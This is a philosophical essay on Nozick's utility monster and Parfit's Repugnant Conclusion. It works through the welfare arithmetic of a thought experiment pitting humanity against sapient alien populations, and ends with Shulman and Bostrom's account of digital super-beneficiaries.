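# Utility monsters and killing one sentient population to save another

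## What would it mean to weigh planets of sapient beings against humans?

Under utilitarian ethical theories, the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, no matter whose welfare it is. Beings with far more to gain or lose than everyone else, like the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, have long posed a difficulty for these theories. Nozick's monster was a single creature, but the same difficulty can arise between whole populations, where one with a great deal at stake might survive only if another dies.

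Suppose there are N planets, each home to 8 billion sapient non-humans. They reason, make plans and understand themselves as persons do, and none of them has threatened anybody. They will live if left alone, but Earth's 8 billion humans will all die unless someone kills every inhabitant of all N planets. This is the planets case. In the reverse case, killing Earth's 8 billion humans is the only way to save the non-humans or to give them some great benefit.

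Both are constructed examples, and their details matter. Because the non-humans are innocent, nobody can justify killing them as self-defence. Because killing is the only way, there is no room for the compromises that writers on such conflicts tend to seek. For example, in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and turning the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. They argue that neither side would give up much, since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars.

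The reverse case mainly tests people's reasons. Someone who would kill the non-humans because humans have more to lose should also be willing to kill the humans if the non-humans had more to lose. If they accept the killing only when humans benefit, they are relying on something other than welfare.

### Published relatives of the two cases

*Cosmic Trolley* (2008), a blog post, adapts the puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill either one person or five. It puts humanity on one track and every other species on Earth on the other. But hardly any of those species are sapient, and humans could not last long without them, so the choice does not separate the worth of individual animals from the usefulness of ecosystems.

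*The Ethics of Outer Space* (Baum, 2016) offers a closer parallel. It takes a consequentialist approach to space exploration, judging acts entirely by their results. Baum imagines humanity meeting an extraterrestrial civilisation and giving equal weight to good experiences in every species. If the extraterrestrials were capable of much better experiences than humans, humanity could destroy itself to free up space for them. An impartial humanity could also destroy the extraterrestrials if it thought there was more value on the human side. Baum admits that this may sound absurd, but calls self-destruction here "just a particular case of sacrifice for the greater good."

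Six years earlier, Baum's *Universalist Ethics in Extraterrestrial Encounter* had applied the same idea to a stranger case, in which two civilisations race to be the first to commit suicide. Neither side has to be confused for this to happen. In the 2016 version, humans value good experiences and find that the extraterrestrials are better at having them, while the extraterrestrials value flourishing ecosystems and find that humans are better at looking after them. Each civilisation therefore has a reason to sacrifice itself for the other.

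In these scenarios nobody needs rescuing, and one civilisation dies so that there can be more or better lives elsewhere. The scenarios are therefore most like the version of the reverse case in which the non-humans stand to benefit. Baum and Owe's "Difficult Question" is whether humans should accept replacement by something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die. This is even further from rescue, since the superior thing need not exist yet. Baum and Owe find the question hard even though they think it is plainly wrong to favour a species just because of which species it is. They explain that the difficulty is largely about whoever is alive when the choice arises, and only partly about humans, whereas in the planets case there are living beings on both sides.

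### Welfare, standing and constraints

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and "utility" usually means the same thing. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Baum distinguishes two of the main candidates, having good experiences and getting what one wants, and the cases can be described using either.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking utilitarians at AI companies, describes this sum as all pleasure minus all suffering across every sentient being, with no preference for any species. Total utilitarianism differs from views that maximise average welfare, on which an extra planet of equally happy people adds nothing by itself. Combining the gains and losses of different individuals into one overall judgment is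 called aggregation, and adding them up is the simplest way to do it.

A sentient being can feel, and a sapient being can also reason, plan and understand itself as a person does. A mouse is presumably sentient but not sapient. Either kind of being can be a moral patient, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake. A painting is not a moral patient, so someone who slashes it may wrong its owner but not the painting itself.

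Moral standing is how much a moral patient's interests count, and what protections it has, compared with others. It is easily confused with welfare. Baum holds that a unit of welfare counts the same in a chicken as in a human, but still expects a utilitarian to save the human in most cases, because a human life is longer and probably has more good experience in it. The two differ in welfare, but their interests get equal weight. Standing can differ on grounds other than welfare. Ćirković and Katić (2022), who use "standing" and "status" interchangeably, argue in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* that some extraterrestrials might rank above humans because they reason better about morality and act consistently on their conclusions.

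A side constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to another that holds even when breaking it would bring a better result. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others, and a side constraint against killing would explain why. Total utilitarians recognise no such limits, except as useful rules of thumb. Baum says that no rule should forbid torturing one person outright if it would spare many others from torture.

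### The utilitarian sum

Let h be the welfare that an average human loses by dying, and s the welfare that an average non-human loses. Each is the welfare that the rest of the life would have contained. If nobody acts, 8 billion humans die and the loss is 8 billion × h. If someone kills the non-humans, the loss is N × 8 billion × s. The 8 billions cancel, so killing maximises welfare only if

h > N × s

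With ten planets, the sum comes out as follows.

| Welfare lost per death | Loss if the humans die | Loss if the non-humans die | What maximises welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = s (equal lives) | 8 billion s | 80 billion s | Letting the humans die |
| h = 5s | 40 billion s | 80 billion s | Letting the humans die |
| h = 100s | 800 billion s | 80 billion s | Killing the non-humans |

A fivefold advantage per life is therefore too small to justify the killing, while a hundredfold advantage is far more than enough. At h = 100s, the break-even point is 100 planets. A total utilitarian who accepted that ratio would have to kill the inhabitants of 99 planets, 792 billion sapient beings, to save 8 billion humans, but would have to let humanity die if saving it meant killing the inhabitants of 101.

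The 8 billions cancel, so the condition is the same for planets as for one human and N non-humans in a single room. If wiping out a civilisation is worse than killing the same number of scattered individuals, it is for a reason this sum leaves out.

In the reverse case, killing the humans to save the non-humans maximises welfare if N × s > h, so two planets are enough when lives are equal. The result is more unsettling when killing the humans would benefit the non-humans rather than save them. If each non-human would gain an amount b, the condition becomes N × b > h, so with ten planets each inhabitant has to gain only a little more than a tenth of what each human loses.

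Baum's version of equal treatment adjusts pleasure for its intensity and duration, and a gap between h and s can come from either. If humans had 40 good years left and the non-humans had eight years of the same quality, h would equal 5s. If humans had 50 years left and the non-humans had five, with each human year ten times as good, h would equal 100s. Both h and s are also averages, so the result would be the same if a small minority of humans had nearly all of the welfare.

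The sum also leaves out descendants, whom a strict total utilitarian would count. Baum notes that Earth should stay habitable for a few billion more years, and that a civilisation able to collect all of the Sun's energy could be a billion times larger than Earth allows. If only one side had a future like that, the figures in the table would be negligible by comparison. The simple form of the case assumes that neither side has such an advantage.

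### More welfare each, or more members

A population's total stake is the number of its members multiplied by what each stands to lose. Eight billion beings who each stand to lose 100 units of welfare therefore weigh as much as 800 billion who each stand to lose one. AI Frontiers warns that artificial minds might feel much more pleasure than humans and might also vastly outnumber them.

The two routes can also favour different populations. *Totalism animals and the repugnant conclusion* defines totalism as the view that one population is better than another if and only if it has higher total welfare, with each unit counting the same in every species. The paper notes that small animals need far fewer resources than humans, so the same resources could support many more of them, but that humans may be capable of "higher pleasures" that animals cannot have. Totalism alone does not settle whether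 the animals' greater numbers or the humans' higher quality of life would have the larger effect on total welfare.

*Humans are utility monsters* counts about 10^15 other creatures when it includes ants, and perhaps 10^20 when it includes nematodes, which are tiny worms. For the deaths of 8 billion humans to outweigh the deaths of that many worms, each human would have to lose more than 12 billion times what each worm loses. The essay argues that people who find this obvious are treating humans as the utility monster. That doesn't quite follow, since nematodes may feel nothing at all, in which case they lose nothing by dying and their number doesn't matter. This objection doesn't apply to the planets case, where the non-humans are sapient.

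The two routes also require different evidence. A census could establish how many non-humans there are, but showing that each human has a hundred times as much to lose would require a way to compare experiences across species, which is much harder to get.

### What people could be disagreeing about

The planets case raises several questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Two people who both reject the killing may therefore disagree about everything else in the case.

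- Is the welfare gap real? The ratio h = 100s is an assumption. A convinced total utilitarian could refuse to kill anyone simply because they do not believe it.
- May anyone add up the gains and losses of separate individuals? No single non-human suffers a loss of N × s; each loses s. Rejecting addition does not automatically protect the non-humans, either. At h = 5s and ten planets the sum favours them, but a comparison of one human with one non-human at a time favours the human.
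- Do the two kinds of being have equal standing? A reader of AskPhilosophers, a website where the public puts questions to philosophers, asked whether one alien about as intelligent as our distant ancestors would be as important as one person. The reader saw trouble both ways. A yes seems to raise chimpanzees to the level of humans, and a no seems to place humans below any cleverer aliens. Standing can change the result even when welfare stays fixed: if human welfare counted three times over, the 40 billion in the middle row of the table would become 120 billion, and killing would win.
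- Is killing worse than failing to save? Whoever acts in the planets case kills the non-humans. Whoever holds back kills nobody, and lets the humans die. The sum treats these deaths alike, so a person who accepts every number in it might still refuse to act.
- May humans favour humans? This is a separate matter from standing, since a parent can put their own child first without believing that other children matter less. It also depends on who is choosing. A human might appeal to loyalty, but a visitor from some third civilisation, faced with the same planets and the same numbers, would have no such tie to appeal to.

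## How does the utility monster argument work?

The utility monster first appeared in a discussion of animals. In *Constraints and Animals*, a few pages of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether there are any limits to what people may do to animals. He defends a state that does little more than protect people's rights, and he relies on side constraints that forbid sacrificing one person for the good of others. Animals are useful to his argument because most people assume that no such constraints protect them.

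### From the cows to the monster

Nozick starts with someone who feels like snapping their fingers to music but knows that, through a strange causal connection, the snap will kill 10,000 contented, unowned cows. If snapping would be wrong even if the cows died painlessly, then animals count for something. Nozick is puzzled by the view that killing animals is wrong only because it makes the killer more likely to harm people. If killing animals were not wrong in itself, someone who kept the difference between animals and people clearly in mind could do it without becoming more dangerous to people. He asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives to hand.

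It is harder to say how much animals count. Nozick imagines that he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but that a cow is standing in front of the only place to swing it, so he would smash its skull. He could exercise in other ways, but they would be slightly less fun. Anyone who objects to the swing but accepts eating meat needs a principle that forbids killing a cow for the extra fun of swinging a bat but allows killing one for the extra pleasure of eating it. Nozick thinks the extra benefits Americans get from eating animals do not justify it. But he admits that a conflict between two judgements does not show which one to give up, so a determined meat-eater could decide that the swing is acceptable.

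Nozick then tries out "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", after Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Under this position, people may sacrifice an animal whenever other animals or humans gain more than the animal loses, but strict side constraints protect every human. Nozick calls the position "too minimal", but he thinks it at least gives two kinds of philosopher a reason to count animals morally. Psychologists have since run experiments to test how far people think this way.

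He suggests to a Kantian that there should be something between a person and a stone. He then describes a table for a utilitarian in which each row is a policy, each column is an individual organism, and each entry is the happiness that organism would get from that policy. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the highest total. Every column counts once, so a pig has the same standing as a person. If pigs have less capacity for happiness, though, their entries will be smaller and will affect the totals less.

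The slogan protects humans too strongly. It forbids causing a person slight discomfort even to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and Nozick suspects that the constraint should relax in such a case. A thoroughgoing utilitarian makes the opposite mistake and would make a person suffer to spare an animal only slightly more suffering. Nozick finds this unacceptable even when it would spare another person the greater suffering.

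Utility monsters "get enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others" than those others lose, so utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to the monster. Nozick applies the same reasoning to people and animals. Suppose people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, and always gain far more from each sacrifice than the animal loses. The slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" would then require, or at least allow, people to sacrifice animals almost every time. Nozick suggests that this "makes animals too subordinate to persons."

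Nozick uses the idea twice, first with humans as the monster's victims and then with humans as the monsters. The passage is as much about how humans treat other creatures as it is about utilitarianism. Under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," humans could not be sacrificed to the monster, but a cow could still be killed if its death brought some human a large enough benefit. Nozick concludes that utilitarianism is incomplete even for animals, though he doesn't work out what is missing.

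The slogan also leaves unclear whether the constraints protect the sapient inhabitants of another planet, who could be people without being human. Nozick uses the word "people" in the slogan, but in his fuller statement of the position the constraints protect "human beings". If the constraints cover only humans, the inhabitants fall under the utilitarian half of the slogan, and humans may kill them whenever h > N × s. If the constraints cover all people, nobody may kill the inhabitants, whatever the result of the sum. Nozick raises a similar question, whether superior visitors from another galaxy could sacrifice humans, but leaves it open.

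### The steps of the argument

Nozick states the objection in two sentences. Spelled out, it looks something like this:

1. If total utilitarianism is true, people ought to do whatever leaves the greatest sum of welfare.
2. There could be a being that gains more welfare from every sacrifice of others than those others lose.
3. If that being existed, sacrificing everyone else to it would leave the greatest sum of welfare.
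4. So if total utilitarianism is true, people ought to sacrifice everyone else to such a being.
5. But that would be wrong.
6. So total utilitarianism is false.

The word "every" in step 2 matters because the being's gain has to exceed the victim's loss for each person, down to the last. A being that gained hugely from its first few victims, but gained less from each later one than that person lost, would be entitled only to the first few.

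Step 2 is also the step that the philosopher Derek Parfit attacked, because he doubted that anyone could imagine a life as good as the monster's would have to be. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, replies that utilitarians can't just point out that no monster exists now, because a moral theory has to give acceptable answers about possible beings as well as actual ones, and somebody might one day build such a being.

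Nozick expects his readers to share the judgement in step 5 and gives no separate argument for it in the passage. A utilitarian can deny it. This is probably why he says only that the theory is "embarrassed" by the monster, not that the monster refutes it.

The argument about devourers has the same structure, except that humans replace the monster and the slogan replaces utilitarianism. Its version of step 2 needs no imaginary creature, since plenty of people already believe that humans have far more at stake than animals do. Its version of step 5 is weaker, because many people see nothing wrong with humans eating cows, whereas nearly everyone objects to a monster eating all of humanity.

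### What exactly is wrong with feeding the monster?

People can accept step 5 for different reasons. In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), Chappell distinguishes three complaints that the example makes easy to confuse.

Someone might complain that utilitarianism demands too much, because it tells ordinary people to give up everything they have, including their lives, when another being would benefit more. A theory that told people to give nearly all of their income to strangers would face the same complaint, so it isn't specific to utility monsters.

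Someone else might object that feeding people to the monster violates their rights. This objection is about what the feeder does to the victims, so it would also apply if a surgeon killed a healthy patient to save five ordinary patients who needed organs.

Chappell thinks the only objection distinctive of the utility monster is that it seems absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's. To isolate this objection, he suggests asking who should get resources that nobody owns yet. Giving them to the monster takes nothing from anyone and violates no rights, so if it still seems wrong, the reason must be that the monster is a single individual whose interests are outweighing everyone else's.

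Two examples in the comments on the forum essay *Humans are utility monsters* show how much the complaints can differ. In the first, four people survive an accident on a spacecraft, three of them badly wounded. Rescue is three days away, and the air will last all four of them one day or one of them four days. The three wounded crew members give up their lives so that the fourth can live. The commenter considers this a real utility monster, since one person gains a life while the others lose a day each, and thinks most readers would find it reasonable. Another commenter linked to *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the 1884 English case in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a dying cabin boy for food. Like the wounded crew, the boy probably had little time left, but he did not choose to die. This suggests that much of the horror of sacrificing people to a utility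 monster comes from the rights complaint.

This is also the complaint that fits best with the rest of Nozick's book. He thinks that people are separate, each with one life to lead, so a gain to one person cannot make up for a loss to another. Nozick accuses utilitarians of believing in a "social entity" that gains when some of its members suffer for others, much as a patient gains by enduring a painful operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that utilitarians need not believe in any such entity. They can say that it is rational to keep losses as low as possible, whoever bears them, and that a person who accepts the operation is only a special case, in which all the losses and gains fall on one individual.

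The encyclopedia also describes an ambiguity in Nozick's claim that nobody may justifiably sacrifice some people for others. It may mean only that a larger gain to others is no reason to impose the sacrifice, or it may mean that whoever imposes it wrongs the victim. In the planets case, the second, stronger claim forbids killing the non-humans. The weaker claim only removes the utilitarian reason for killing them, so someone might still do it out of loyalty to humanity.

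The objection that one individual could outweigh everyone else hardly applies to the planets case, since 8 billion humans would benefit. The rights objection applies in full. The demandingness objection applies mostly to the reverse case, where a human doing the killing might have to sacrifice their own life and everyone they know.

### A monster needs large gains, not a high total

Marginal welfare is the extra welfare someone gets from one more unit of a resource. It usually falls as a person gets more, so a meal does more for someone who is starving than for someone who has just eaten. A utilitarian with a unit to give away gives it to whoever has the highest marginal welfare, regardless of how well off that person already is.

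A utility monster must gain more welfare than anyone else from each extra unit of resources, but its total welfare can be low. It could even be the most miserable being in the population. This fits Nozick's wording, which refers to "gains". Some later writers, including Barta, misquote the line as "greater sums of utility", which makes it sound as if the monster has to be enormously happy.

Edgeworth, an economist and a utilitarian, put this idea into a formula almost a century before Nozick. According to Baccini's *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth in 1877 defined a greater capacity for pleasure partly as "a greater increment of pleasure for the same increment of stimulus". He gave each being a pleasure function that rises more and more slowly as the stimulus grows, multiplied by a number k for the being's capacity. He then asked how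 to divide a fixed amount of stimulus to produce the most pleasure, and concluded that beings with more capacity should get more.

Edgeworth did not mean this as an objection to utilitarianism. He thought that "sound utilitarianism" was never meant to let a famous gorilla called Mr. Pongo "count for one". He also applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes. Baccini argues that inequality was built into the system from the start. The formula itself is arguably not at fault, since it counts every unit of pleasure equally and only allows for some beings producing more of it. The problem is the values of k, which Edgeworth based on a being's supposed place in the "order of evolution" and not on any measurement of pleasure. Setting h at 100s in the planets case likewise needs a justification.

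A simple version of Edgeworth's function shows how large an advantage a monster needs. Suppose a being with x units of resources has welfare a√x, where a measures how good it is at turning resources into welfare. Its marginal welfare is a/(2√x). If one being's marginal welfare is higher than another's, moving a small amount of resources from the second to the first raises total welfare, so the total is highest when everyone's marginal welfare is equal. That happens when each being's share is proportional to a².

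If 100 units of resources are split equally among one monster with a = 100 and 99 ordinary people with a = 1, the monster has a welfare of 100 and everyone else has a welfare of 1, for a total of 199. The utilitarian split gives the monster 10,000/10,099 of the resources, or about 99 units. This raises its welfare to about 995, lowers each ordinary person's to about 0.1, and raises the total to about 1,005. The utilitarian split stays the same if the monster also has a constant torment that lowers its welfare by 2,000 whatever it receives, even though its welfare after taking 99% of everything is then about −1,005, far below anyone else's.

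The result depends heavily on how many others there are.

| Who has the advantage | Everyone else (a = 1) | Share they take | What each of the others keeps, compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 being, a = 100 | 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 being, a = 100 | 8 billion | About 0.0001% | Almost all of it |
| 1 being, a = 89,000 | 8 billion | About half | About half |
| 1 being, a = 890,000 | 8 billion | 99% | 1% |
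| 80 million beings, a = 100 | 7.92 billion | 99% | 1% |

To take half of the world's resources, a single being would have to be about 89,000 times better than a human at turning them into welfare. But a group making up one percent of the world's population could take 99% of the resources if its members were only 100 times better than humans, so it is much easier to imagine a population as a utility monster than an individual.

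The last column of the table suggests an exact definition. An S-utility monster is a being that, under utilitarianism, leaves each ordinary person at most a fraction S of an equal share and gets everything else. A being qualifies if its marginal welfare is at least as high as each ordinary person's when they each have S times an equal share and it has the rest. The comparison is with each person separately, not with their total, because any given unit can go to only one of them. By this test, the being in the table's first row is a monster at S = 0.01. If welfare grows with the square root of resources, no being is a monster at S = 0, because an ordinary person's marginal welfare rises without limit as their share approaches zero.

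An S-collective utility monster is a group that does the same thing collectively. Its members may not be monsters individually, because they compete with each other for resources. The 80 million beings in the last row are an example.

A group can even become a collective monster just by living longer. Suppose that O people live K times as long as the other N people, but get the same welfare as anyone else from a year with given resources. The long-lived have to spread what they receive over more years, so an extra unit does more for them. Utilitarianism ends up giving everyone the same amount per year of life, and therefore gives each long-lived person K times as much in total. The long-lived are an S-collective monster if

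K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1) × N/O

If the two groups are the same size, the long-lived must live 19 times as long as the others to leave them with only a tenth of an equal share. One long-lived person among 99 others would have to live 901 times as long. Real differences in lifespan are much smaller. The longer-lived half of Australians live about 40% longer than the other half, so the shorter-lived half would keep about 83% of an equal share. Long-lived Australians are therefore a collective utility monster with S at about 0.83, though few people would find that division monstrous. The formula gives the value of S, but deciding how small S has to be before the division becomes unacceptable takes a moral judgement. The size of S would hardly matter to Nozick, since he objects to taking from some people because others would gain more.

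The marginal reading makes monsters only somewhat easier to believe in, because the total rises only if the monster gains more than everyone else combined loses. In the row where one being takes 99% of the resources of 8 billion people, it gains about 79 billion units of welfare, where one unit is the welfare of an ordinary person with an equal share. The monster can start out miserable, but its welfare must still be able to rise by an enormous amount, so a version of Parfit's doubt remains.

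Killing also differs from dividing resources. The planets case depends on the total welfare left in each life, h or s, rather than on marginal welfare, the amount anyone would gain from more resources. The two can differ greatly. The tormented monster has the strongest utilitarian claim on the resources, but it would lose nothing by dying if its future is as bad as its present.

Even without torment, the two sums can give different results. Suppose that humans have a = 10, that the inhabitants of ten other planets have a = 1, and that everyone has the same resources and the same number of years left. Then h = 10s, and the killing sum is a tie. But if the two sides had to divide a common stock of resources, utilitarianism would give the humans about 91% of it, because shares depend on a², while the killing sum depends only on a. So a population can be a collective utility monster over resources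 without having enough at stake to justify killing anyone.

### Are humans already utility monsters?

*Humans are utility monsters* takes Nozick's remark about devourers much further than he did. The essay supposes that the monster gets more utility because its brain is more developed, so that it makes finer distinctions and forms more abstract thoughts than the lesser minds around it. There is one such monster and a million others, and everything anyone does is for the monster. Most people find this repugnant. The essay then multiplies both sides by nine billion, which gives nine billion monsters and 9 × 10^15 others. That is roughly the human population alongside the ants. (The author found many web pages repeating a figure of 10^15 ants, but no original source for it.)

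As evidence that people already accept this arrangement, the essay points out that nobody planning a hydroelectric dam adds up the harm to the squirrels in the valley. It also claims that critics who object that utilitarianism might require killing all the nematodes to save one human are worried about the wrong thing. If they think that humans matter so much more, they should worry that with enough nematodes, utilitarianism might forbid it.

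The dam is weaker evidence than it seems. A utility monster's gains outweigh its victims' losses when both are counted, but the people planning the dam never count the animals' losses. The essay itself says that modern societies give roughly zero weight to the welfare of non-humans. Some of what humans do to animals might be justified if the animals' welfare were counted fairly, but some of it surely wouldn't be, such as killing 10,000 cows with a snap of the fingers.

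Several commenters raised better objections. One argued that humans are the "wrong kind" of more capable because they get less and less from each extra dollar. At some point the next dollar does more for a nematode, and from then on the two have to share. Barta similarly accepts favouring a being that needs more, so long as everyone can eventually have enough. But diminishing returns guarantee the others only a share, which may be small. The square-root monster has diminishing returns and still takes 99%. Another commenter likewise said that the result could be almost as repugnant as a monster that takes everything.

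Another objection is that welfare does not add up across individuals. On this view, value depends on the variety of mental structures that exist. A human brain contains many that no nematode has, and each new human adds more, because people have different memories. Nematodes are so alike that, past a certain number, extra ones add nothing. If this is right, humans can outweigh any number of nematodes without being utility monsters. But the same reasoning does not show that humans outweigh any number of inhabitants of other planets, who would have memories and lives of their own.

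Other commenters doubted that anyone can compare the welfare of such different creatures. One could not see how to rank the experiences of a human and an alien, let alone put numbers on them. Another suggested that the comparison might even favour the worm. A nematode has 302 neurons, and if 15 of them signal pleasure when it bites into a tasty protozoan, that might be pure bliss. Someone replied that a car's warning light also responds to a full tank, and nobody thinks the car is satisfied. Neither side could settle the matter, which is also a problem for the essay, because its nine billion humans count as utility monsters only if humans really do feel more.

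The most ambitious proposal in the comments divides the world into agents and objects. Agents are sentient creatures that society judges worthy of moral consideration, and society converts their utility to a common scale, like exchanging currencies. If an average day is worth 100 units to one agent and 200 to another, both days count the same. Nematodes are objects, which matter only as far as some agent cares about them. Under this proposal, no agent can be a utility monster, because a greater capacity for utility doesn't count. In the planets case, if the inhabitants qualified as agents and everyone had equally many average days left, h would equal s by definition, and killing the inhabitants of even two planets to save Earth would be worse than letting the humans die.

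Critics of the proposal asked where to draw the line between agents and objects. One described a degenerative brain disease that slowly reduces a person to a vegetative state, with no obvious day on which they stop being an agent. The essayist added that once people develop AI, humans will become the objects.

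## Could one being or population have so much more at stake?

Feeding the utility monster would leave billions of people on starvation rations, and even a small part of the monster's resources could relieve much of their misery. Under utilitarianism, the monster may keep that part only if it would gain more from it than those people would. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this would require the monster's life to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know.

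Parfit asks readers to think of the luckiest person they know, and then of a life a million times as much worth living. The gap between those two lives would resemble the gap between the best human lives and the life of a contented oyster, if oysters are conscious. He thinks nobody can imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way". He calls the utility monster a deep impossibility, meaning that it could exist only if the laws of nature, including those of human nature, were very different.

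Parfit thinks the example still has some use, because even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle. But he doubts that people's reactions to a being they can't picture should count for much. He suggests that if they could picture it, it might seem like a god to them, and they might become less sure of their right to equality with it.

The planets case needs a much smaller gap than Nozick's. His monster is one being against billions, whereas 8 billion humans against ten planets need only a little more than ten times as much to lose per head. The gap can also come from the other side having very little to lose. It is easy to imagine one person with 40 good years left and another with five months, a ratio of about 100. So Parfit's doubt is only a weak reason to reject h = 100s. It is a stronger objection in the reverse case, if the non-humans are supposed to have lives a hundred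 times better than a good human life.

### Parfit's other monster

Parfit replaces Nozick's monster with a very large population. He compares population A, ten billion people with a very high quality of life, with a much larger population Z, whose members have drab lives, barely worth living, with very little happiness in each. If a life in A contains 100 units of welfare and a life in Z contains a tenth of a unit, Z has the greater total once it has more than ten trillion members. Parfit compares Z to a heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each, which could hold more milk than a few full bottles.

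Total utilitarianism implies that a large enough Z would be better than A. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he describes Z as "another Utility Monster" because its greater total well-being comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of any one of them.

Z is easier to imagine because it has no extraordinary members. A person only has to imagine a life that is barely worth living, and then suppose that very many people have such lives. Nobody can picture ten trillion people, but people can understand the number, whereas they have no idea what a life a million times better would contain. Z is also only technically impossible. Parfit accepts that nobody with limited resources could produce the greatest sum of happiness in this way, but more resources would make it possible without any change to the laws of nature.

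Parfit asked which of two populations it would be better to have, whereas in the planets case both populations already exist. The same arithmetic applies, because enough planets can outweigh any fixed advantage per life. Here the utility monster is the population that someone would have to kill, and its size is the reason not to kill it.

### Is there a limit to how good one life can be?

Some philosophers go further than Parfit and suspect that no life, however long or pleasant, could contain more than a certain amount of welfare. Chappell supports this with a choice between 50 more good years for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 100 more good years or instant death. If 100 good years were worth twice as much as 50, the two options would have the same expected welfare. But the gamble seems irrational, even for someone who would never become frail. Chappell's explanation is that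 much of a life's welfare comes from a few core projects, which fit within a normal lifespan, so years beyond that add only a little.

This is evidence that extra years become less valuable, but their total value could still have no limit. Parfit illustrates the difference with two series, which he uses for the value of extra people. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never reaches 2. If successive centuries of a life were worth the amounts in the first series, the life's value would have no limit, but it would take about 10^43 centuries to reach 100 times the value of the first. Someone might also refuse Chappell's gamble only because they dislike risk, and that wouldn't be evidence about how welfare adds up. And a species whose core projects took ten thousand years might have a much higher limit than humans do.

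Even a firm limit on how good a life can be would cap only one side of the ratio. If no life could be more than twice as good as a good human life, no being could lose more than twice what a human with such a life ahead would lose. But s would still have no minimum, so humans could have a hundred times more at stake than beings whose lives are short or drab.

Suffering seems different. Parfit imagines two ways for human history to end. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for 50 years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for 50 years minus a day. Each person in Hell Two suffers very slightly less, but Hell Two is surely much worse. If there were a limit to how bad suffering could be in total, then beyond some point one more person's agony would not be bad at all. Parfit finds this much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

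His argument is about suffering spread over many people. Chappell applies it to a single being that is in torment and can't die, and so constructs a monster with an unlimited claim to relief. This assumes that the thousandth year of agony is about as bad as the first, which seems reasonable, since pain doesn't involve a core project that someone could finish early on.

### Paths to a super-beneficiary

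Parfit quotes a writer called Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. An engineer picks the boiler that turns coal into steam most efficiently, and Mackay thought it would be just to pick the beings that turn resources into happiness most efficiently. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if someone could build such beings. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources, and a super-patient if its interests count for more because its moral standing is higher.

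Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which minds running on computers could get more welfare from resources than humans do. Some of these work only under particular theories of welfare. Welfare is pleasure minus pain under hedonism, and getting what one wants under preference theories. Objective-list theories include things like knowledge and friendship that are good for people however they feel about them. The planets case depends on what each being would lose by dying, so the last column below adds a question for that case.

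| Path | What is different | Theory of welfare it needs | Does one being lose more by dying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copying is fast and cheap | Any | No, there are just more beings |
| Cost of living | The same life takes fewer resources | Any | No |
| Subjective speed | A calendar year contains more experienced time | Any that values a longer experienced life | Yes |
| Hedonic skew | More of life is pleasant | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure | Yes |
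| Hedonic range | Pleasures are more intense than any human's | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure | Yes |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants are easy to satisfy | A preference theory | Only if the wants depend on staying alive |
| Preference strength | Wants are stronger | A preference theory and a common scale | Yes, if the scale is right |
| Objective goods | Knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue exceeds human levels | An objective-list theory | Yes |
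| Mind scale | Minds are much larger or smaller than human ones | Any, plus facts about how welfare grows with size | Probably, for larger minds |

The simplest way for an individual to have more to lose is to have more experience in the same amount of time. Computer chips run at billions of cycles per second, millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could plausibly run thousands of times faster than human minds. A mind that experienced a thousand years in each calendar year would lose a thousand years of experience if it died a year early. But if Chappell is right about core projects, most of those years would add little.

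The case for a wider hedonic range relies on evolution. An animal can lose all of its remaining chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would have no such reason to make pleasure weaker than pain, so they could perhaps build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human torments. Hedonic skew requires only ordinary pleasures that don't fade through boredom and tolerance, as they do in humans.

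A mind might not even have to be conscious to benefit from having preferences that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. This preference is satisfied without anyone giving anything up, but it would also stay satisfied if the mind died, because the stars would still be there. Some preference theories wouldn't count such a preference at all. Parfit, for example, excludes unreasonable preferences, like an obsession with counting the blades of grass on a lawn.

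Objective-list theories allow for a digital "super-achiever" that pursues ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation, or a digital mind that sustains more and deeper friendships than a human could. A related view treats welfare as flourishing, meaning the use of one's characteristic capacities. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could at least equal humans at that, but they are less sure what flourishing far beyond the human level would mean.

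If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, resources do the most good when used to build huge numbers of tiny minds, and if welfare grows faster, they do the most good in a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be human.

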